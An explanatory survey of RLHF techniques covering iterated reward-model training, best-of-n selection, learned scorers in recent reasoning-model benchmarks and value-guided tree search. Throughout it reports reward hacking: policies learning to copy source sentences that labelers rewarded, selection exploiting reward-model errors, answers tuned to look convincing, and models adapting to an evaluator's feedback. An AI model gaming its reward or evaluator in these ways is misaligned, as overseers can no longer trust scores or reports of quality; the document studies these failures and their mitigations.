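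The online policies also learned to copy whole sentences, which nobody had intended. They did so 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news. Labelers still preferred their summaries to human-written ones, by 96 to 4 and 84 to 16 respectively, apparently because checking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers thought the human summaries were better. Retraining on fresh labels keeps a reward model close to the labelers' judgments, even when the labelers are taking shortcuts.

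Although online collection gave the best summaries, Ziegler and colleagues had three complaints about it:

- The software had to run labeling, reward modeling and reinforcement learning as one system, which slowed its development, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.
- The team could not easily work on one part at a time. To find a fault, they often had to switch back to offline training, fix it there, and then return to the online system.
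- Labels had to come back quickly, typically within about 30 minutes according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which left little time to check them. By the time the labeling company noticed that a worker was careless, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's choices.

Poor quality control, the third complaint, may have done the most damage, because the team blamed it for their failure to notice that labelers were rewarding copying.

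### Training in rounds

As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches. Developers would label a batch of the pretrained model's answers, train a reward model on those labels, then freeze it while they train the policy. After that run, they would collect labels on the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and repeat. Labelers could then take days instead of minutes, and engineers could work on one part at a time. An earlier dialogue study, which they cite, found in simulation that batches worked about as well as continuous labeling.

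In each round, the reward model learns from the previous policy's answers, and the new policy then trains against it, so the last reward model is always one policy behind. If developers wanted to use it to judge the finished policy's answers at inference, they would need one more batch of labels after the last training run.

Anthropic adopted a schedule of this kind for an early assistant with 52 billion parameters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models, which they call preference models, were less reliable at high scores. They suspected that too few of the labeled answers were good enough to earn such scores. A policy trained to score well should produce answers in that range, so they gave each new policy to their crowdworkers and collected comparisons.

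The helpfulness data came from three sources. Crowdworkers first made 44,000 comparisons of answers from an assistant that had not been through reinforcement learning. They made another 52,000 with a best-of-n system that usually took 16 samples. The last 22,000 came from policies trained with RLHF, which Anthropic replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. The best-of-n system used an early reward model at inference, but only to gather data. The extra sampling made the system slower, and when crowdworkers pointed this out, Anthropic raised their pay.

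Bai and colleagues call this process "online", but they trained new reward models and policies each round instead of continuing to train the previous ones. They trained the reward models on the old and new labels together, and the policies from the initial assistant. They worried that RLHF would make the policies' answers too uniform to be very useful for training the reward model, so they deployed several versions to the crowdworkers at once.

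Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the third batch. But the preferred assistant also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings, so the team ran a fairer test. They trained one policy with 44,000 comparisons from the first source and another with about 15,000 from each of the three sources, using the same settings. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

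The test shows that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons between weaker ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates, because a third of the mixed data came from the 16-sample system. Bai and colleagues note that their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, which may also have made the later labels better.

Retraining also did not make the reward model's predictions accurate. Crowdworkers' ratings of the updated policies rose significantly during training but did not match the reward model's predictions. The final reward model, trained on all the data, chose the same answer as the crowdworkers in 74 percent of held-out comparisons from the first source, 70 percent from the second and 67 percent from the third. As the answers improved, it became harder to tell which of two was better.

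Meta followed a similar schedule on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. To limit distribution shift, Meta gathered comparisons of the latest models' answers before each new round of tuning. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and kept public preference data in the mix, hoping to make reward hacking less likely.

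Up to RLHF-V4, the developers used rejection sampling without PPO. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated several answers to each prompt. The developers kept the answer that the best available reward model scored highest, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate the chosen answers. This uses best-of-n to make training data, so users don't have to wait for the extra samples. The developers also trained the smaller Llama 2 models on these answers. After RLHF-V4, they followed rejection sampling with PPO in each round.

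The developers trained RLHF-V3 only on answers sampled from RLHF-V2. The model improved overall but became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines of poetry. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier rounds. They say this solved the problem but give no figures.

Each reward model started from a checkpoint of the chat model, so that the two would share the same knowledge. *Llama 2* explains that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favor hallucinations. A reward model that has never learned a fact cannot tell a correct statement of it from a plausible invention, so its scores would not train the policy to produce the correct one. The same argument counts against InstructGPT's small reward model, which had presumably learned far less than the largest policy it scored.

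Labeling also became harder in Meta's project as the chat models improved, with annotators more often saying that one answer was only negligibly better than the other or that they were unsure. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of the pairs in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7 percent of the pairs that annotators found nearly equal. Each label therefore provides less information in later rounds, when the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

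The developers also used the reward models to compare candidate versions of the chat model. They checked whether the scores were suitable for this by having three annotators rate each of a set of answers on a seven-point scale, and the average reward rose with the rating. The scores therefore gave some indication of quality across different prompts, which the training does not guarantee. This is encouraging for using a score threshold at inference, though an average trend can hide large errors on individual answers.

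To guard against overoptimization, the team also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on public data. It saw no divergence between the two kinds of score and suggested that regular updates to its own reward models might be why. Meta's reward models still favored the final model over ChatGPT more strongly than outside judges did. GPT-4 preferred it by a smaller margin, and human evaluators, who used a different set of prompts, rated the two almost even, with the 70-billion-parameter model winning 36 percent of comparisons and tying 31.5 percent.

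It is hard to tell how common such rounds are today. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the practice as widespread in industry, but two of the three papers it cites for this are the 2022 papers on InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant. At least one recent recipe, Rufus-Air, has no such rounds and uses another team's reward model.

### How much each round adds

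Wolf and colleagues tested the method under controlled conditions. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In place of human labelers, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. In each of an experiment's four rounds, the gold model compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The team then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

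Over the rounds, the trained reward model's scores came closer to the gold scores, and the policies improved. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues' estimate also implies diminishing returns.

The team trained the reward model on three sets of labels: the latest round only, an equally large sample from all rounds, and all the labels. Using all the labels worked best, and the other two did about equally well. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons still produced a much better reward model than training on the first 1,000. The gold scores of first-round policies dropped below zero when their KL divergence exceeded about 200, while those of fourth-round policies stayed positive with all three methods. Fresh labels therefore helped even when the number of labels stayed the same, and having more labels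 helped further.

The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the supervised model every round and training with the improved reward model was the most robust option. When training continued from the previous round's policy instead, overoptimization carried over. That policy did not recover after the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but it did not catch up with the first option within four rounds and could not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

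These results fit what the two companies did. Bai and colleagues retrained their policies from the initial assistant every time, and *Llama 2* mentions starting each new version from the base model. The drawback is that each round discards the previous policy's training and has to repeat it.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither method was clearly better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as pooling all the data. Since such a small increase in size changed the ranking of methods, the details may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. The study also used a simulated labeler, free of fatigue, shortcuts and changes of mind, so it leaves out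 the problems that troubled Ziegler's team most.

### Adapting the reward model without new labels

New labels are the expensive part of each round, and two groups have tried to do without them. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, used the trained policy's answers to improve the reward model. In the better of their two methods, the policy wrote ten answers to each instruction, and a program grouped those with the same meaning. If the largest group was large enough, the researchers treated an answer from that group as preferred and an answer from another group as rejected. They added these artificial comparisons to the human ones, retrained the reward model on both, and trained a new policy starting from the supervised model.

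Human judges preferred the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4 percent of the time, up from 55.1 percent. The test used 805 instructions, so chance could account for the difference. The method also assumes that the policy's most common answer tends to be its best, which is more plausible for a factual question than for a poem.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes a different approach, which is to keep the old comparisons but change how much each one counts. A reward model cannot match human judgment perfectly on every possible answer, so training has to trade accuracy in one place for accuracy in another. Ordinary training favors the answers that the supervised model tends to write. The correction shifts the emphasis toward answers that the current policy π is likely to write, by multiplying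 the loss on each comparison by a weight:

w = [π(y_preferred | x) · π(y_rejected | x)] / [π_SFT(y_preferred | x) · π_SFT(y_rejected | x)]

Here π_SFT is the supervised model that wrote the answers. If the current policy is three times as likely as π_SFT to write the preferred answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. On average, the weighted loss on the old answers equals the ordinary loss on the current policy's answers, provided labelers would judge the same pair the same way. Developers can calculate the weights from the two models' probabilities, without new answers or labels.

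The researchers first tried this on a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward model with four hidden units, far too small to learn the whole reward. Standard PPO improved at first, then stalled as the policy moved into a region where the reward model was wrong. When they reweighted the data and retrained the reward model, it became accurate near the current policy. After three stages, the policy was close to the best possible.

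Language is harder, because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes each token in a pair of 50-token answers 10 percent less probable than before, the pair's weight falls to about 0.00003. A handful of comparisons could then dominate training. To prevent this, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which makes them nearly equal. With that exponent alone, a pair that has become a million times more probable counts only 1.4 percent more than one whose probability hasn't changed.

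They trained the policy in three stages of 100,000 samples, with a newly weighted reward model for the second and third. Each time they changed the reward model, they also reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy, since the new reward model should be accurate on that policy's answers. They used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model to provide the labels and evaluate the results. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the policy's answer scored higher than a reference answer under this separate model.

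| Task | Policy | Standard RLHF | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Pythia, 1 billion | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summarization | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summarization | Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Summarization | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Short chat answers | Pythia, 1 billion | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Short chat answers | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.1 | 69.5 |

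Only the first row is an average of several runs. The gains on summarization are large, and they also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels and the final judgments. The study's own implementation of Lang and colleagues' method did worse than standard PPO on summarization.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the new KL reference rather than the reweighted reward model. In separate single runs on summarization, standard PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two stages and 71.7 percent with three, so the reweighted reward model added between one and four points. Results in the main experiment varied by about two or three points across random seeds, so the reweighted reward model's contribution is uncertain. Standard PPO with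 a weaker KL penalty did not match the full method.

More frequent retraining of the reward model made the results worse. Runs that retrained it after every 25,000 or 50,000 samples ended with lower gold scores than those that retrained it after every 100,000. The researchers suspect that the value model was the cause, because they reset it whenever the reward changed and it made poor predictions until it had adapted to the new reward. GRPO has no value model, so this problem need not apply to methods that update the reward model at every step.

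## WebGPT: keeping the reward model to choose among answers

A reward model used after training must be accurate on the current policy's answers, and retraining maintains that accuracy. Shortly before InstructGPT, OpenAI built a system that used its reward model after training. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser, wrote up to 64 answers to a question, and the system returned the one its reward model scored highest. OpenAI also used PPO to train the same policy against the reward model, so the project directly compares using a reward model to choose answers with using it to train the policy.

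### Sixty-four attempts at a question

In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), the policy answers questions using a text-only browser. At each step it reads a summary of the current page and issues a command, such as to search, click a link or save a quotation. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the saved quotations and cites them. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

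People provided about 6,000 demonstrations of how to research and answer a question, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations produced the starting policy. The reward model started from that policy and was trained on about 16,000 of the comparisons. For best-of-n, the team sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers.

At 175 billion parameters, the answer the reward model ranked highest out of 64 beat a single answer from the imitation-only policy in 68 percent of human comparisons. The PPO policy beat the same baseline in 58 percent. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of 0.75 and 0.32, so selection improved the score more than twice as much as PPO training. Combining PPO with selection gave little benefit over selection alone, and the team left PPO out of its final systems. In 56 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred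 the best system's answers to those that human demonstrators wrote using the same browser.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better. It used more computation per question. Because the web is unpredictable, it also helps to make many attempts, visit more pages and judge afterwards which visits were useful. Selection also doesn't need the tuning that PPO does. Finally, most of the comparisons covered answers from the imitation policy and from best-of-n, so selection may have exploited flaws in the reward model less than PPO did.

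The last of these reasons limits how far the result applies to PPO in general. Anthropic kept collecting comparisons of its RLHF policies' answers, and OpenAI might have found a smaller gap if it had done the same for WebGPT.

WebGPT gives two possible explanations for the disappointing results of combining PPO with selection. Both optimize against the same reward model, whose flaws PPO may already have exploited. PPO also makes the policy's answers more alike, so there is less to choose from among 64 samples. If these explanations are right, keeping the reward model helps most when the policy has not been trained against it.

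Best-of-n selection did not seem to overoptimize the reward model at these sample sizes. The team trained a second 175-billion-parameter reward model on separate data, and its scores predicted human preferences for best-of-n answers well. Its scores were less reliable for policies trained with PPO.

In WebGPT, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 0.4. At that rate, a reward model with 175 billion parameters would be only about two points more accurate than one with 6 billion, although the trend for size was noisy.

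### What the extra answers cost

WebGPT's reward model was as large as its policy, whereas InstructGPT's was 3.4 percent of the size of its largest policy. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so scoring an answer takes the same fraction of the computation needed to write it. With InstructGPT's largest policy, writing a 300-token answer takes about 105 trillion operations and scoring it takes about 3.6 trillion.

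For best-of-16, the system writes and scores 16 answers, at a cost of 16 × 1.034, or about 16.5 times that of a single unscored answer. Fifteen of the 15.5 extra units pay for the additional answers and only about half a unit pays for all the scoring. (This leaves out the cost of reading the prompt, which the 16 samples can share.)

The extra compute depends on the size of the reward model relative to the policy. With a reward model as large as the policy, best-of-16 would take 32 times as much compute as a single answer. With InstructGPT's 1.3-billion-parameter policy and the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, it would take about 90 times as much, mostly for scoring.

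Waiting time need not grow sixteenfold, because separate processors can generate the answers at the same time. Scoring an answer is also faster than generating it, since the reward model processes all the tokens in one pass. But the system has to wait for the slowest answer, and it can't show the user any text until it has chosen one.

Nakano and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation at inference, it was usually worth having the reward model choose among several answers, but not too many. Their efficient combinations were 4 answers from a 760-million-parameter policy, 16 from a 13-billion-parameter policy and 64 from the largest. Sixteen answers from the 13-billion-parameter policy took about as much computation as 1.2 answers from the largest.

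### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n changes the distribution of answers that users see, even though the policy's weights stay the same. The size of the change follows from a short calculation. Let u be the fraction of the policy's possible answers, weighted by probability, that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. The KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones is therefore

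log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8. The average of u is n/(n + 1), which is how often a selected answer outscores a fresh one.

| Answers sampled | KL divergence, at most | Outscores a fresh answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value when the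 n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice, which is usually the case for long answers.

The last column of the table concerns the reward model's ranking, not people's preferences. WebGPT's best of 64 answers should score higher than a fresh answer 98.5 percent of the time, but labelers preferred it only 68 percent of the time. Much of the difference arises because the winning score can be only slightly higher, and the reward model itself predicts only a modest preference when the gap is small.

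The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 10 takes about 60,000 answers per prompt, whereas the policies of Wolf and colleagues passed 200 during PPO. The same KL divergence may not be equivalent when it is reached by selection rather than training. Still, the number of answers a developer can generate limits best-of-n in a way that does not apply to PPO.

### Training the policy to imitate the selection

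Developers can pay for the extra answers during training instead of at every request, by teaching the policy to write in one attempt what best-of-n would have selected, as Meta did with Llama 2's rejection sampling. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND* (short for best-of-N distillation), start from a formula for the distribution they want the policy to match. When repeated answers are rare, it is approximately

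π_n(y | x) = n · p(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π_ref(y | x)

where p(y) is the probability that a fresh answer from the reference model scores no higher than y. With n = 16, the highest-scoring answer becomes 16 times as probable. One at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as probable, and a median answer falls to about a two-thousandth of its former probability.

The best-of-n distribution has the same form as the ideal RLHF policy, with log p(y) as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as the strength β of the KL penalty, so best-of-16 corresponds to β = 1/15. The reward depends only on an answer's rank, so an answer that scores far above the others gets no more reward than one that barely beats them. The logarithm also makes avoiding bad answers matter more than finding excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make reward hacking less likely, but they did not test this.

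Imitating best-of-n directly takes a lot of compute for large n, because every training example requires n samples. The team avoids this by imitating best-of-2 repeatedly. Once a policy matches the best of two answers, taking the best of two from that policy amounts to the best of four, and ten such rounds amount to the best of 1,024.

The practical version samples one answer per prompt from the policy and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights. The policy learns to imitate the higher-scoring anchor answer. Its own answer gets a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and no penalty otherwise. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is log 2, the value the formula gives for p(y) = 0.5. The team also adds KL penalties that keep the policy near the anchor.

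Google used this method for several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, it reached higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, at all four penalty strengths tried for REINFORCE. The comparison used the reward model's own score, so it is weak evidence of whether people would prefer the answers. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n leads to overoptimization, and each round of their method raises the effective n.

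### Reward hacking without training

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can exploit flaws in the reward model even if the policy never trains on its scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring of many answers is often one that the reward model overrated.

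Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score from the reward model. Best-of-16 would then return a worthless answer 1.6 percent of the time, best-of-1,000 would return one 63 percent of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost always would. An accuracy test on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the flaw.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed this trade-off mathematically. They measure how far the average true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of a better policy, and prove that once n is large enough the shortfall is at most a constant times

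R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n

Here R is the maximum reward, and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the policy's answers. C measures how much more likely the better policy is to give its answers than the sampled policy is. The first term shrinks as n grows, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows with n, because more samples are also more likely to include an answer that the reward model scores far too high.

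The best n therefore depends on the reward model. Halving the reward model's typical error raises the best n by a factor of about 1.6, ignoring the logarithm. The team also proved that in some cases the growing term reflects an actual loss that no choice of n can remove. The smallest shortfall that best-of-n can guarantee is proportional to ε^(2/3), which for small errors is much larger than the ε of the best possible method.

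Their remedy, which they call inference-time pessimism, gives each answer a weight

w(y) = max(0, (r(x, y) − c) / β)

where β sets the degree of caution, and the program picks the cutoff c so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through the sampled answers in random order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. A high score makes an answer more likely to be returned but cannot guarantee it.

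In the example above, suppose that ordinary scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that β = 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8 and the largest weight is 10, so the system returns the worthless answer about 1 percent of the time, however many samples it draws. Best-of-14 reaches the same average score and returns the worthless answer 1.4 percent of the time, so the method is only slightly better here than a well-chosen n. Its main advantage is that drawing too many samples does no harm, although someone still has to choose β.

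The experiments also support this. The table shows how much selection changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. The figures are percentage changes from single-answer accuracy, with margins of error of about one point.

| Reward model's parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
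| 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, selecting from thousands of answers was worse than not selecting. With the two strongest, the remedy did no better than ordinary best-of-n, even with the best β for each case. On two other benchmarks, many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect this is because the tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal for such tasks. On the evidence so far, a better reward model helps more than a better selection rule.

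Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows for steady improvement. If the reward does peak, the peak is easy to find because there is only one turning point.

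One proposed method, soft best-of-n, picks among the n answers at random with probabilities proportional to exp(λr), where r is an answer's score. Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which higher scores stop correlating with higher quality among the selected answers. The HedgeTune algorithm finds this λ from a sample of answers that have both a reward model score and a measure of true quality.

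To test this, the team built a proxy score that was correct for 95 percent of 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed among the top 5 percent. Once n reached about 50, soft selection raised true reward by 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n. A second test used 44-million-parameter reward models trained on a gold model's choices, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Wherever overoptimization appeared, tuning λ or n recovered the peak reward.

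HedgeTune's weakness is that it needs some measure of true quality. People or a larger judge can supply this once, for a sample of prompts, but the setting that works best on average may be wrong for a particular prompt. Calibration also cannot correct errors that the labels share with the reward model. Nakano and colleagues warn that WebGPT's training rewarded references that labelers would find convincing, even when those references presented the evidence unfairly. Labelers checking the selected answers could be misled in the same way.

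Reward hacking is also possible when a system feeds scores back to the policy. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that a language model can adapt its answers to an evaluator's feedback within a conversation, without any change to its weights.

### The case for and against keeping the scorer

A developer who keeps the reward model can correct it without retraining the policy. If labelers discover that it overrates apologies, a corrected version can take effect as soon as it is ready. But the reward model can only choose among answers the policy writes. If 5 percent of the policy's answers to a prompt are good, even a perfect reward model choosing among 16 samples would find a good one only 56 percent of the time.

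Keeping the reward model also lets a provider change the strength of optimization from one request to the next. Khalaf and colleagues show that best-of-n sampling closely approximates the ideal RLHF policy when n is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution, with a KL gap below 0.007 when scores are evenly spread. A provider could then imitate a stronger or weaker KL penalty by changing the average number of samples, instead of training a new policy for each value of β.

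A system can also reserve extra computation for the prompts that need it. Using best-of-16 for a tenth of all prompts would take about 2.6 times as much computation on average as generating one answer per prompt, compared with 16.5 times if every prompt got 16 answers. In Snell's lecture slides, *Scaling Test-Time Compute*, the policy can also revise an answer several times in sequence, and a verifier picks from the resulting chain because revision sometimes spoils a correct answer. Choosing the mix of revisions and independent attempts based on a question's difficulty did better than independent attempts alone, with as little as a quarter of the computation. The saving depends on being able to tell in advance which questions are hard.

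However, users wait longer for a selected answer, the provider pays to generate text that nobody reads, and each additional sample raises the chance of selecting an answer that the reward model overrates. WebGPT's disappointing results from combining PPO with best-of-n suggest that this last problem is worst when the policy has already been trained against the same reward model. For ordinary chat, where a single answer is usually acceptable and quality is hard to measure, these drawbacks probably outweigh the gain. Best-of-n is better suited to difficult math and programming problems, which make up most of the examples that AI companies have described.

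### Learned scorers in recent systems

OpenAI reported a large gain from selecting among answers when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 percent of problems on the AIME, a difficult high school math exam. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83 percent, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. The last ten points are not all due to the scorer, because the number of attempts also increased.

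For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI selected 50 submissions per problem using public tests, tests written by the model and a learned scoring function. The system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random selection.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, outscored the earlier system on the same problems with a much simpler selection method. For o3, OpenAI sampled 1,000 solutions per problem, compared with 10,000 for each part of a problem in the earlier system. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the outputs, so the policy now did some of the selection itself.

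Anthropic has described learned scorers in several benchmark runs. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8 percent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using a learned scoring model and as much computation as 256 independent attempts. The scoring model kept improving results past the point where majority voting leveled off.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The system made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests, and used "an internal scoring model" to choose among the rest. This raised Opus 4's score from 72.5 to 79.4 percent and Sonnet 4's from 72.7 to 80.2 percent. The gains combine the effects of the tests and the scoring model, so the scoring model's own contribution is unknown.

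Four months later, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 percent with single attempts, so the newer model achieved without selection much of the gain that selection had given Sonnet 4. Selection still helped Sonnet 4.5, which scored 82 percent with the same procedure, according to the trade publication R&D World.

Other systems choose among answers without relying mainly on a learned score. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) grouped candidate programs by behavior, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn. With this method, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI. For the same contest, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes generating 40 candidates in each of up to 50 rounds and adding the official judge's verdicts on earlier submissions to the prompt.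 Those verdicts are correct by definition, so the policy cannot hack them as it could a learned score.

Companies have disclosed less about the scorers. Samadi and colleagues note that the methods behind proprietary models' reported IOI gold medals are often undisclosed. For the Claude 4 results, Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, the scoring model's size or its training method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a reward model kept from RLHF or one built for the purpose. Benchmark results also do not show that customers get the same sampling and scoring. Anthropic stated that the deployed version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not offer parallel sampling.

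## PPO-MCTS: keeping the value model to guide generation

Best-of-n uses most of its computation on finished answers that no user sees. A system could drop bad starts early and use that computation on better ones if it had a scorer that could judge partial answers. A standard reward model is poorly suited to this because developers train it only on finished answers.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such training does not constrain the scores of unfinished answers. In the paper's extreme example, a reward model gives every unfinished answer a score of 0 and every finished answer its proper score. This model fits the labelers' comparisons as well as any other, but using it to guide generation would change only the last token.

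The value model doesn't have this problem, because PPO trains it on unfinished answers and updates it along with the policy, but developers usually save and release only the policy. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the value model and used it for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the look-ahead method used by the Go program AlphaGo.

### How the search picks a token

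Before committing to a token, PPO-MCTS builds a tree whose root is the text so far and whose branches each add one token. The tree grows through S simulations, each with four steps:

1. Select: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising branches until it reaches text it has not explored.
2. Expand: the policy computes probabilities for the next token, and the program adds a branch for each of the k most probable ones.
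3. Evaluate: the value model scores the text at that point. If the answer is already complete, the reward model can score it instead.
4. Back up: the program carries the score back to the root, updating the estimates and visit counts along the path.

In the first step, the program chooses the token a that maximizes

Q(s, a) + c · p(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the text so far, Q(s, a) is the estimated value of adding token a, and p(a | s) is the policy's probability for a. N(s) counts the visits to s, N(s, a) counts the visits to the branch for a, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for tokens that are likely under the policy but that the search has rarely tried.

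In one of the paper's examples, the policy must continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. It favors "bad", which leads to a negative sentence. Suppose c = 8 and N(s) = 16. Suppose also that "bad" has a probability of 0.5, nine visits and an estimated value of 0.2, while "person" has a probability of 0.2, three visits and an estimated value of 0.9. Both tokens get a bonus of 1.6. Adding the bonus to the value gives 2.5 for "person" and 1.8 for "bad", so "person" gets the next simulation. After the last simulation, the program draws the actual token with a probability that rises with its visit count.

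The backup step also applies PPO's KL penalty. Leaving out a discount factor, the update is

Q(s, a) = V̄(s′) − β log[ p(a | s) / p_ref(a | s) ]

where s′ is the text with a added and V̄(s′) is the average value of what the search has found beyond it. Computing the penalty requires the reference model at inference. A developer can leave it out, but Liu, Cohen and colleagues warn that this makes reward hacking more likely.

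PPO-MCTS also starts each new branch of the search at its parent's value, whereas standard MCTS starts it at zero. Values from PPO can be in the tens, so if branches start at zero, the first one tried can look far better than the rest and the search stops exploring.

### Better text at a high cost

The first test was to continue a negative prompt with positive text, or a positive prompt with negative text, in at most 20 tokens. The policy was a GPT-2 model trained with PPO, with a sentiment classifier as its reward model. Ordinary sampling from this policy produced the target sentiment 52 percent of the time when the target was positive and 65 percent when it was negative. The search, with 50 simulations per token, raised these rates to 87 and 91 percent.

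The classifier provided both the training reward and the measure of success, so the human ratings are a more independent check. Crowdworkers rated the search's text more positive than ordinary samples in 49 percent of comparisons and less positive in 27 percent, and the figures were similar when the goal was negative text. But they judged the ordinary samples more relevant to the prompt, by 44 to 37 percent when the goal was positive text and 50 to 30 percent when it was negative.

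Gains were smaller on the other tasks:

- When the policy had to avoid toxic language, the average score of the most toxic of 25 samples fell by 34 percent. Crowdworkers found the search's text less toxic in 27 percent of comparisons and more toxic in 19 percent.
- When the policy wrote background facts for a question-answering model, that model's accuracy rose from 58.7 to 59.1 percent.
- For a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, the average reward rose from 1.72 to 1.75, and the human win rate was 5 points higher than without search.

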